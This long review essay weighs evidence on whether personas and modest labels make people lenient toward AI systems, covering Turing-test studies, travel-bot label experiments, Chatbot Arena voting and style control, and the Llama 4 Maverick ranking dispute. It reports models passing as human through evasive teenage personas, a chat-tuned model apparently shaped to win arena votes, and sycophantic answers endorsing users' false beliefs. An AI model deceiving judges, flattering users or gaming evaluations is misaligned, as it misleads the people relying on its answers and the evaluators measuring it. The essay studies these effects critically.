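In their 2024 test, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a lightly revised Dragon prompt, and the models' pass rates were close, at 50 and 54 per cent. They had also switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 and replaced volunteer judges, who could play repeatedly, with paid participants who each played one round. Any of these changes could have helped GPT-3.5, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the persona worked as an excuse.

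Both language models in the 2024 experiment had the same persona, and only the type of witness varied, so the experiment's 54 per cent result cannot show how much the persona contributed. *Identity from the Outside* mistakenly describes the persona prompt as the decisive thing that the experiment varied.

The published version of the two-party study also reports a pass rate of 77 per cent for GPT-4o with a persona. In the three-party study, GPT-4o without a persona won only 21 per cent of its rounds. The two scores cannot be compared directly to measure the persona's effect, because the three-party format is also harder for machines.

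In one of two small experiments within the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen varied only how many spelling and grammar mistakes the model was told to make. More mistakes went with higher pass rates in all three comparisons: 24 against 20 per cent for one prompt, 39 against 12 for another, and 50 against 35 for Dragon. The 12 per cent figure comes from 16 games. A typo can make a model's text look more human without making the judge expect less of its answers, so these results point towards imitation rather than lowered standards. But a judge might also take bad spelling as a sign of a less educated writer and make allowances.

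In the other experiment, Jones and Bergen kept the prompt the same and changed the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Dragon's pass rate was 50 per cent at the higher temperature and 30 per cent in 80 games at the lower one. Other prompts showed no consistent pattern. The 20-point difference with the same character shows that it is risky to attribute a score to a persona when anything else about the model has changed. They also found that small edits to a prompt had unexpected effects, and that an edit that helped one prompt might do nothing for another.

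The largest test of this kind was Human or Not, an online game from 2023 in which players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or with one of several language models playing a variety of characters. Wellyanto and colleagues report more than 1.5 million players. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games. They were right 73 per cent of the time when the partner was a person and 60 per cent when it was a machine, so the machines had a pass rate of about 40 per cent.

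The variety of characters makes it unlikely that a single persona produced the result, but the conditions favoured the machines. Each turn lasted at most 20 seconds, which ruled out complicated questions, and players had to spend some of their two minutes proving that they were human. The game also included no simple program, such as ELIZA, that could be used to check how many players were attentive. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the game's prompts in their own 2023 test, which allowed five minutes per conversation, and it passed in 21 per cent of 43 games.

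### Changing only the personality

An experiment in Mexico came closer to isolating the effect of character. In *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024) translated another of Jones and Bergen's 2023 prompts into Spanish and added Mexican slang and local news. They then had GPT-4o play three young women from well-off families in Monterrey. Camila was agreeable, Emilia neutral and Valentina disagreeable. These differences came from settings based on a standard personality questionnaire, with items such as being kind to almost everyone or starting quarrels.

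Each of 102 students talked to all three for five minutes and judged them separately. They called Camila human in 63.7 per cent of cases, Emilia in 56.9 and Valentina in 52.0. León-Domínguez and colleagues had predicted this order, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.233). Chance alone would produce differences at least this large almost a quarter of the time. The paper's title nevertheless states that agreeable prompts increase the likelihood of being mistaken for a human.

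The students also chose which of the three had seemed most human. Camila got 49 votes, Valentina 30 and Emilia 23, a split that would be unlikely if personality made no difference. But the votes did not rise steadily with agreeableness, since Valentina, the least agreeable, came second. Perhaps students found a rude witness more like a real person than a bland one, as some judges did with ELIZA.

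The experiment has other weaknesses. It included no human witnesses, so nobody knows how often these students would have called a real person human. A general readiness to say "human" could have pushed all three scores above 50 per cent. Emilia, the neutral character, was also not very neutral. People in a preliminary study rated her agreeableness at 4.15, much nearer to Camila's 4.75 than to Valentina's 2.8. Camila's prompt was inconsistent, giving her high marks for kindness but also for coldness and finding fault with others.

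Agreeableness is also unlikely to have excused wrong answers, since it gave Camila no better reason than Valentina had to be ignorant or misunderstand a question. If the personality did make a difference, it was more likely because students enjoyed talking to Camila or didn't expect such warmth from a machine. Students mentioned her empathy in their comments, but also slang, typing mistakes and natural pauses, which all three prompts encouraged or the researcher introduced when typing out the replies by hand.

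### Newer models and a persona written by the model

In UC San Diego's account of the three-party study, Bergen says that models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so. If so, some of the credit for the 73 per cent belongs to the researchers who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply in the paper that every AI system needs some instructions and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a good reason to accept that the system passed, but it leaves open whether it did so because judges made allowances for the character.

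The Finnish test of May 2026 suggests that a newer model can work out much of the character for itself. *Cultural Competence in Context* took its prompt from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, which was given a description of the test and asked to suggest one. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who chats casually and does not know everything. This person could forget details, answer evasively and change their mind, and was to avoid "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". Like Jones and Bergen, the model combined excuses, hidden knowledge and an informal style.

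With this prompt, judges performed at chance. The model's style seems to have misled them more than the character's evasions. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 assessments, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In the wrong assessments, they took the machine for the human because they mistakenly assumed that a language model could not write the way Finns talk.

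The researchers also told the model to make each answer about as long as the human's, so judges could not use short replies to tell the witnesses apart. The model still did well, but the test does not show how much the persona helped, because no judge talked to the model without it.

A persona could excuse much less in the Personal Imitation Game, run by Wellyanto and colleagues. Their system imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages, and the judges were friends and colleagues who knew how the author wrote and thought. A judge who knows the real person will not accept a wrong answer merely because a stranger of the same age might have given it. The judges still chose the system over the author in 7 of 20 rounds. That rate is not distinguishable from chance, but a test of 20 rounds could detect only a very large difference. The rules also limited judges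 to set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and banned questions about shared memories.

Machines did not always pass in other tests from 2026. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group chats in which everyone judged everyone else. People sometimes, but far from always, took the models for humans. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 73 per cent of recordings of spoken dialogues. Neither result shows what a persona contributes, but the second test used speech, whereas the high win rates come from typed chat, where lower-case letters and missing full stops can help a model pass as human.

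All the prompts with large effects changed several things at once. When GPT-4.5 adopted the persona of an introverted 19-year-old, it also began to write shorter messages, use slang, drop punctuation and admit to knowing less. The rise in its win rate from 36 to 73 per cent reflects all these changes together. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that researchers still need to find out which features of a prompt make a model seem human. Even a win rate above 50 per cent does not by itself show whether judges were lenient.

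Jones and Bergen also suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, too, had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. The human witnesses answered as themselves, and a 39-year-old who answers politely in full sentences may look more like a chatbot than a model playing a teenager does. If the role helped people as much as it helped GPT-4.5, the model's advantage would come more from the role than from the model's skill in playing it.

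## Does a modest persona raise ratings when people know they are talking to a machine?

A modest persona can raise ratings, but the best evidence comes from a system that did its job well. In one experiment, people who thought a travel bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager later rated it as more usable than did people who thought it was modelled on an expert, although the same hidden staff answered everyone. Other experiments found no such benefit, and some found that people rate a system higher when they expect more of it.

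People who know they are talking to a machine cannot blame a strange reply on a boy's poor English, as Goostman's judges could. But describing a bot as "modelled on a toddler" can still affect customers' ratings by changing how well they expect it to perform.

### Contrast and assimilation

When a machine does better than its modest label suggests, contrast theory predicts that the label will raise its rating, and assimilation theory predicts that the label will lower it. A simple formula can express both:

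rating = performance + k × (performance − expectation)

"Performance" here means the rating the machine would get from someone whose expectation was exactly right. A positive k produces contrast, and a negative k produces assimilation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine deserves 4 out of 5, a modest label leads people to expect 2, and an impressive label leads them to expect 5. If k is 0.25, the machine gets 4.5 with the modest label and 3.75 with the impressive one. If k is −0.25, it gets 3.5 with the modest label and 4.25 with the impressive one.

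In both cases, people who read the modest label end up thinking better of the machine than they did at the start, so a rise in someone's opinion after using a machine is not evidence of a contrast effect. To detect a contrast effect, researchers have to compare the final ratings of people who read different labels.

### A travel bot modelled on a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people to chat with a bot to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, and to choose a hotel and two flights. Five customer-support workers secretly played the bot, searching a database and replying in a neutral tone. This was a Turing test in reverse, since the participants took humans for a machine. Khadpe and colleagues excluded 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human,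 which left 140.

Before the chat, each participant either read that the bot was modelled on one of four characters or read no description. Earlier raters had judged the "toddler" warm but not competent, the "inexperienced teenager" neither warm nor competent, the "shrewd travel executive" competent but cold, and the "trained professional travel assistant" both competent and warm. The workers did not know which description a participant had read.

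The table compares the two low-competence labels with the two high-competence ones, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The order of the ratings reversed, as contrast theory predicts. The usability questions covered how frustrating the bot was, how easy it was to use, how much time people spent correcting things and whether it met their requirements. Competence labels accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in usability ratings after the chat and 12 per cent of the variation in intention to adopt. Vocabulary did not differ significantly between the conversations, so the workers probably did not serve customers any better when the bot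 was labelled a toddler.

A shift in standards can't fully explain the result, because someone who merely judged the bot by the standards for a toddler would have no reason to want to use it more.

Khadpe and colleagues write that participants found the bot less competent than the impressive labels implied. But the average usability ratings do not show disappointment, because people who read those labels also rated the bot higher afterwards than they had expected to, at 3.58 against 3.10. The bot exceeded the expectations of both groups, and by more in the group that read modest labels. People who read no description had expected 2.99, almost as much as those who were promised an expert. The modest labels therefore lowered people's existing expectations, while the impressive ones hardly raised them.

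People who saw a warm label expected a warmer bot than people who saw a cold one (3.53 against 2.71), but after the chat the two groups rated its warmth similarly (3.64 and 3.50). Warm labels still made people keener to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), and those people typed more words and stayed about four minutes longer. The label's warmth did not affect their intention to adopt the bot. Khadpe and colleagues count these results as partial support for assimilation, since people behaved more warmly towards a bot they expected to be warm.

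### How modest does the label have to be?

A second experiment used five warm characters of increasing competence, with about 20 people per character. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler clearly stood out. A "middle schooler", about Goostman's age, scored between the toddler and the student but did not differ reliably from any other character. On desire to cooperate, the middle schooler had the lowest average of the five (3.52, against 4.50 for the toddler).

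In this experiment, a slightly modest persona raised ratings little or not at all. A toddler could not do a travel agent's job, so people may have taken that label as a warning to expect almost nothing, a warning they would not get from a believable 13-year-old persona.

Modest labels also made people less interested in trying the bot. In a third experiment, 80 people read one of the original four descriptions but never used the bot. Their interest in trying it averaged 1.50 out of 5 for the low-competence characters and 2.95 for the high-competence ones. They also rated how likely they were to cooperate with the bot and to tolerate its errors, and these two ratings together averaged 1.58 for the low-competence characters and 2.80 for the high-competence ones. So before a conversation, people did not expect to be more patient with a bot described as a toddler than with one described as a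 professional.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers could attract users with a competent character and lower expectations once the chat begins, for example by having the bot say it is still learning. In an organised evaluation, the organisers assign the judges, so a system can benefit from a modest persona without losing people who would have chosen not to try it.

### The bot did its job

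The travel experiments show that exceeding a low expectation can earn credit. They did not test whether people forgive failure, because capable humans played the bot and participants kept chatting until they had completed the task. Contrast theory predicts some leniency towards failure when expectations are low. In the formula, with k at 0.25, a machine that deserves 2 out of 5 gets 2 when people expected 2 and 1.25 when they expected 5.

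The bot had small failures. When people asked about something outside the database, the workers said they did not have that information. One participant who expected a warm but not very competent bot asked many questions to test its abilities. The bot could not answer them all, but the participant still said they very much wanted to use it again. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people tolerate gaps in knowledge better when they expect little. That is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the number of gaps, so the participant may have been pleased with everything else the bot did. The researchers leave failed tasks and less capable agents to future work.

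### Rating a picture and rating a conversation

Studies of robots' appearance can seem to contradict the travel experiments. For *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (2021), Dennler, Ruan and colleagues collected pictures of 165 robots and ran three studies in which nobody interacted with a robot. In the first, 382 people named the people, animals or objects that the robots resembled. In the second, 803 people rated qualities such as warmth and competence, and in the third, 805 judged what the robots could do.

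If people in a study like this rate a robot that looks like a baby or toddler as less competent, they are reporting an expectation. A robot in a picture cannot do better than people expect, so its childlike look can only lower its competence rating. Khadpe and colleagues likewise found that modest labels lowered expected usability before participants started chatting. The contrast effect appeared only after participants had seen the bot work.

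The length of a test may matter for the same reason. A judge who has exchanged only a few messages with a system has little evidence of its ability and may rely more on the label. People who spend fifteen minutes planning a trip with it have much more evidence.

### Language models with the wrong name

A label can still influence how people judge a system after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. An introductory page named the model and gave scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a better model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to a recruiter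 and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

Before they started, people who had read about a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. Afterwards, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them. The gap narrowed, but the first group's ratings stayed higher and did not cross over with the second's, as had happened with the travel bot. This looks like assimilation that weakened with experience.

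The remaining gap is striking because the people who had read about a better model came away with the more favourable impression even though they were, on average, using weaker ones. Their models were weaker on average because no description can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the weakest.

GPT-5 scored the quality of people's work against a set of criteria. Quality rose with the model's true ability, but the false descriptions had no reliable effect on it. People's feeling that the model had met their expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. This link may partly reflect the same satisfaction measured twice, since people who are pleased with a model are likely to say both that it met their expectations and that it is useful. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants answered the two kinds of question on different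 scales and at different times.

A modest label also changed how people worked on the wordplay task. Those who thought they had a weaker model sent longer, more collaborative messages, while those who thought they had a better one submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's own wording. A system that seems limited may therefore get more help from the people rating it, so that their ratings reflect a different conversation as well as different expectations.

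Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, also found assimilation, with higher expectations leading to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality. Their two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, used short statements to raise or lower expectations before a judgment. The same happened when language models did the judging, so replacing human raters with a model would not remove the problem. *Label Effects* (2026) used eye-tracking and found that, when judging whether a text was trustworthy, people relied heavily on a label saying whether a human or an AI wrote it.

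### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how easy it was to see whether the system had done well. A traveller can tell whether a bot has found a hotel with a spa at the right price, so a good performance can overturn a low expectation. It is harder to judge whether a joke is funny or a suggestion is wise, so people can rely on the label instead. In the study of misnamed models, the label affected people's behaviour most on the wordplay task. But that task always came last, so the effect may instead have grown over the session.

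The labels also differed in how believable they were. A page with a model's name, release year and scores looks like information about its abilities, and people may keep trusting it after a mixed experience. People don't believe that a bot modelled on a toddler has a toddler's abilities, so they may disregard the label as soon as the bot produces a flight schedule and be pleasantly surprised. No experiment has compared the two kinds of label directly, so this is a guess.

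An experiment with less familiar characters gave contrast theory only limited support. In *Great Chain of Agents*, Jung, Qiu and colleagues (2022) had 341 paid online workers classify images or look up information with a text bot's help. The bot appeared as a god, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no character. The researchers suspected that people would see characters higher on this scale, from book up to god, as more competent.

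The bot with the god character scored lower for usability than the bot with no character, at 4.14 against 4.62 for the image task and 4.20 against 4.76 for the information task. This fits the idea that grand labels raise expectations that a simple bot cannot meet. But the book, the humblest character, did not score higher for usability than no character, and workers with the book enjoyed their tasks less. Jung and colleagues found no consistent trend from the humblest character to the grandest. The characters also did not significantly affect how accurately or quickly people worked.

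This study did not closely replicate the travel experiments, because none of its characters was a child and the bot mainly guided people through work they did themselves. Still, it suggests that giving a bot a lowly character is not enough to raise its ratings.

### When the machine fails

Experiments on machines that fail bear more directly on whether people excuse failures, but they mostly vary how cute or human-like the machine is, not how much ability people expect. *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (2021) tested tourism and hospitality assistants that had a cute appearance, voice or way of speaking and failed to provide a service. Yu, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Adorable interactions*, cite this work as evidence that people tolerate a service failure better when the assistant is cute.

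This is the closest evidence that people forgive more failures from a childlike machine. But customers may forgive a cute assistant because they like it, not because they expected less of it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to ask customers before the failure how well they thought the assistant would do and how much they liked it.

Human-like features can also soften people's response to a failure. Rutsatz (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Augsburg in which giving a service robot a human-like voice made customers feel more supported after the robot failed them, though customers can feel supported without thinking the robot did well. Indiana University's *Tolerance for Error in Human-Like AI* describes people as more lenient towards human-like systems that make minor mistakes, such as mishearing a word, but adds that they may also feel freer to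 show frustration or aggression towards these systems.

More serious social mistakes can have the opposite effect. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports an experiment in which an expressive robot and an emotionless one made identical mistakes in conversation. The expressive robot lost more trust and had less influence on people's decisions. People saw the emotionless robot's errors as mechanical but the expressive robot's as breaches of social rules.

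People can excuse a poor reply because it comes from a machine. An irrelevant reply from a flat, mechanical system seems like a fault, while the same reply from a lively character may seem rude or untrustworthy. Goostman's cheekiness could make an evasive answer believable as human behaviour, but the same cheekiness in a customer-service bot might only annoy people.

Calling a system a machine does not always make people more lenient. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In a follow-up with 604 people, those who watched the "machine" video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. The video explained how a model produces text, which may have made viewers more alert to errors.

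A direct test would give the same assistant either a childlike or an expert character and make it either succeed or fail. If the childlike character raised ratings only when the assistant succeeded, people would be rewarding a pleasant surprise. If it also raised ratings when the assistant failed, people would be judging failure more leniently, although the experimenter would still have to rule out that they simply liked the childlike character more.

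### Which ratings change

The answer also depends on what raters have to judge. In the travel experiment, a modest label raised usability ratings and people's willingness to use the bot again. Lower status may have a similar effect. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which some groups of people liked a health chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it acted as a peer rather than an expert. Neither result concerns how intelligent the system seemed. In the study of misnamed models, the labels affected people's first impressions of a model's intelligence more than how useful and easy to use they expected it to be.

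Little evidence suggests that a modest persona increases trust. The characters that Jung and colleagues tested, from the god to the book, did not significantly affect it. How the system behaves probably matters more. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied how warm, competent and empathetic a language model was in more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. More competent behaviour increased trust and perceived usefulness and reduced frustration, but did not significantly affect how human the model seemed. Warmth affected all of these ratings.

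A clumsy character can therefore make people trust a system less without making it seem less human. Chen and colleagues also found that trust can change separately from how human a system seems. Their companion video led people to credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions and remembering things. The machine and tool videos affected people's trust in the models' output but not their beliefs about the models' minds.

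An evaluator could therefore get different rankings of the same two systems by changing the question. People might say they would rather use the system that had surprised them after a modest introduction again, but that the one with the grander introduction seemed more intelligent.

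## Does a model's character sway chatbot arenas and other human ratings?

A model's character probably sways the votes, but the evidence mostly shows that voters prefer likeable replies, not that they excuse bad ones. On the best-known arena, enthusiastic replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. In April 2025, a chat-tuned version of a Meta model ranked second there, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. There is very little direct evidence that a persona leads arena voters to excuse failures. The models normally answer as AI assistants rather than as characters whose youth or imperfect English could explain a mistake, and the site doesn't ask people why they voted.

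### How votes become a ranking

The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced its method, describes ranking models with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning the results of paired contests into scores. It gives each language model a strength, β, and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

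P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Arena then presents them on a scale like that of chess ratings, where the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

In a 2026 list, Arena gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506 and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 1342. With that 164-point gap, Claude should win about 72 per cent of the votes that choose one of the two. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1493, so Claude's expected share against it is only 52 per cent. A small advantage can therefore change the order near the top of the ranking. If a pleasant manner raised a model's share against an equal rival from 50 to 53 per cent, it would be worth 21 points, more than the 13 between Claude and Gemini.

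### Hiding the name but not the character

Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only anonymous votes count towards the ranking. Since July 2025, a stricter filter has removed conversations in which a user tries to make a model identify itself, for example by asking its name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these conversations account for less than 4 per cent of votes.

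These measures limit voting for a favourite company, but the voter still sees how each model writes. One model may open with a compliment and a joke while the other goes straight to the answer. A regular user may recognise a model by such habits.

Evidence from Arena suggests that familiarity affects votes. Arena had begun turning some single-model chats into contests in which two randomly chosen models each continued the conversation. A model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, and in May 2026 Arena began correcting the scores for this. Voters may have preferred the style they were used to, but a model may also be better at continuing a conversation written by a related model, and the correction does not distinguish between these explanations.

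### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The announcement, which Willison quotes, reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks* reports that this put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But developers could not download this version. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary published soon after the release, noted that many people had found the arena model's behaviour drastically different from that of the Maverick they could use.

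LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups, with the prompts, replies and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's replies as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd.

LMArena and Meta disagreed about who was at fault. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied in a report copied in the AI Incident Database that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and called the model a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. heise online's *Meta cheats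 on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. However, Meta had not mentioned that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

The episode resembles the comparison missing for Goostman, between a version tuned to be good company and one without that tuning. However, the experimental version's replies were longer and more heavily formatted as well as more expressive, and Meta's statement did not explain what else the tuning had changed. The fall from second to 32nd therefore shows how differently voters rated the two versions, but not how much of the difference came from character.

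Arena's rules are now stricter. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a model ranked shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model. This prevents a company from earning a score with a charming model and then releasing a plainer one, but a company can still keep a score earned by a charming model if it releases that model.

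Companies may still test several unreleased variants under code names and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised this practice because it let companies publish only their best scores, and counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Picking the winner from so many variants favours whatever voters like, so a company could end up with a warm and flattering model without anyone intending to make it so.

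### What style control corrects

Arena already had a partial remedy for the attractions of length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula in August 2024:

P(left beats right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right + γz))

Here z measures how much the two answers differ in a feature of style, and γ measures how much that feature sways votes. For length, z is the difference in the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The other features are the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

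Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes 600 tokens and the other 200, so z is 0.5. With an invented γ of 0.5 for length, the longer answer would win 56 per cent of the votes. Plain Bradley-Terry would rate the wordier model 43 points higher. With style control, the length term accounts for the extra votes, and the two models get equal scores.

After the correction, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

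Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational, since nobody randomly assigned long and short versions of the same answers. An answer with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and more accurate. If voters preferred it for its accuracy, style control would wrongly attribute some of that preference to its length. Scale AI, which runs a rival arena, makes a similar correction for length and formatting and also corrects for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

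### Why warmth and humour are harder to remove

Two weeks after the Maverick dispute began, Arena extended the method to tone. It counted emojis and had Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sort replies into five categories from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. A lead of 100 points on Arena's scale would produce a 64 per cent share.

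Those percentages do not isolate the effect of tone, because the replies also differed in content and came from different models. A person with good news is likely to get a cheerful reply, and a better model may also be warmer. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis along with formatting, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone still helped in an analysis that left out the formatting features. These results support the idea that expressive models gain votes from their manner, although Arena acknowledges that positive tone and good answers may be correlated for reasons its analysis cannot separate.

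No fixed correction for warmth can be right, because tone is sometimes part of what the user wants, and discounting it would then penalise a good reply. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, and Arena suggests that some users had asked the model to "roast" them. If so, a polite reply would have failed to do what they asked. Sympathy can likewise be most of the answer when someone writes about a bereavement, and a joke is the whole answer when someone asks for one.

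Humour is even harder to measure. A program can count headings, but someone has to decide whether a joke is funny, and people disagree. A consistent character is also hard to correct for statistically, because analysts can separate the effect of warmth from a model's strength only if the same models are warm in some replies and cool in others. If a model is always warm, analysts can't tell from its votes how it would do otherwise, so to correct its score they have to assume that warmth helps it as much as it helps other models.

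Current rankings correct for style but do not appear to correct for tone. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to the post on tone, the new correction would soon be extended to every category of the ranking, but the changelog, which begins in July 2025, lists no such change up to late October 2026. In August 2025, Arena went back to showing plain Bradley-Terry scores by default for its search ranking, because style affected votes differently there.

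### Do voters forgive mistakes or just miss them?

A voter who prefers a friendly wrong answer to a dry correct one may have missed the mistake, noticed it but cared more about the friendliness, or noticed it and held it less against the model because of its character. The vote doesn't show which of these happened, and only the last means the voter accepted the character as an excuse.

Pairwise voting also hides general changes in leniency. If voters become more forgiving of both models, the better one still wins. But Arena has long let voters say that both answers are bad, as well as choose a winner or declare a tie. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used this option to track voters' standards over time in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

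For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5 per cent in 2023 to 23.3 per cent in 2024. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Individual voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from their first recorded vote. Changes in the prompts or the website did not explain the rise.

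So voters' standards can change a lot without affecting which model wins. The study concerns growing experience with AI, not personas, but the same method could test whether a character makes voters more forgiving. If it does, they should reject both answers less often in contests that include it, even after allowing for the quality of the replies. Arena's analysis of tone can't test this because it reports only which replies won. The votes from converted chats can't either, because Arena counts only those that choose one model.

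The study also found no sign of a momentary contrast effect. Voters were not harsher after a contest with stronger models, which Arena had chosen for them. The travel-bot experiments differed because a label set people's expectations of the bot they were about to use. An arena doesn't introduce its models, so it doesn't set low expectations for them to exceed.

The Maverick contests contain one hint that voters were lenient towards errors. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes its journalist reading through them, baffled that users kept preferring replies that were often incorrect and too long. This is one reader's impression without a count, and the voters may not have checked the facts.

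Experiments with deliberate mistakes suggest that evaluators often miss errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with known flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. A foreign persona would need the opposite, with judges excusing grammatical errors more readily than factual ones. However, the experiment did not present the answers as a learner's work, so it cannot show whether doing so would have made the judges more lenient.

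A confident character can also make raters miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they did not. The instructions changed the content as well as the tone, so the researchers checked the answers for errors themselves. Measured against those checks, crowdworkers were more likely to overlook factual errors in assertive answers. The assertive character hid errors by seeming knowledgeable, so a character like Goostman's, which hesitates and claims not to know, would not hide them this way.

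Flattery can win votes in the same way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues compared answers that corrected a user's false belief with well-written answers that endorsed it. People sometimes preferred the endorsement, more often when the misconception was difficult. They were probably persuaded by a good argument they could not check, rather than excusing an error they had noticed.

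Arena votes still partly reflect a model's ability. In a working paper on Arena's data, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61 per cent of what the average user gained from newer models, and 71 per cent for coding. Coding is also where users can most easily spot a bad answer, because the program fails to run. Character should have the most influence in advice, creative writing and small talk, where users have no such clear sign of a bad answer.

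### Character in earlier chatbot ratings

Before chatbot arenas, researchers who compared chatbots often gave them characters. For PersonaChat, a 2018 collection of conversations, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues gave pairs of crowdworkers profiles of about five sentences each and asked them to chat in character. Researchers then trained chatbots on the conversations. Human judges rated how fluent, consistent and engaging each bot was, and tried to pick out its profile from two candidates. A bot could therefore earn credit for keeping to its character separately from the ratings of its other abilities.

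ConvAI2, a contest held the same year with this data, decided its final ranking by asking people how much they had enjoyed talking to each partner, on a scale from 1 to 4. The winning bot averaged 3.11 and humans 3.48. An ignorant but amusing character could do well on this question without the judges excusing its ignorance, because they weren't asked to assess its knowledge.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google tried to avoid rewarding charm when they evaluated their chatbot Meena in 2020. Raters decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. They were told to mark a reply as not making sense if it was confusing, illogical or factually wrong. The second question was necessary because evasive replies scored well on the first. A trivial bot that answered "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement made sense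 70 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. The trivial bot's replies were never specific, so its average over the two questions was only 35 per cent. Meena averaged 79 per cent and people 86 per cent.

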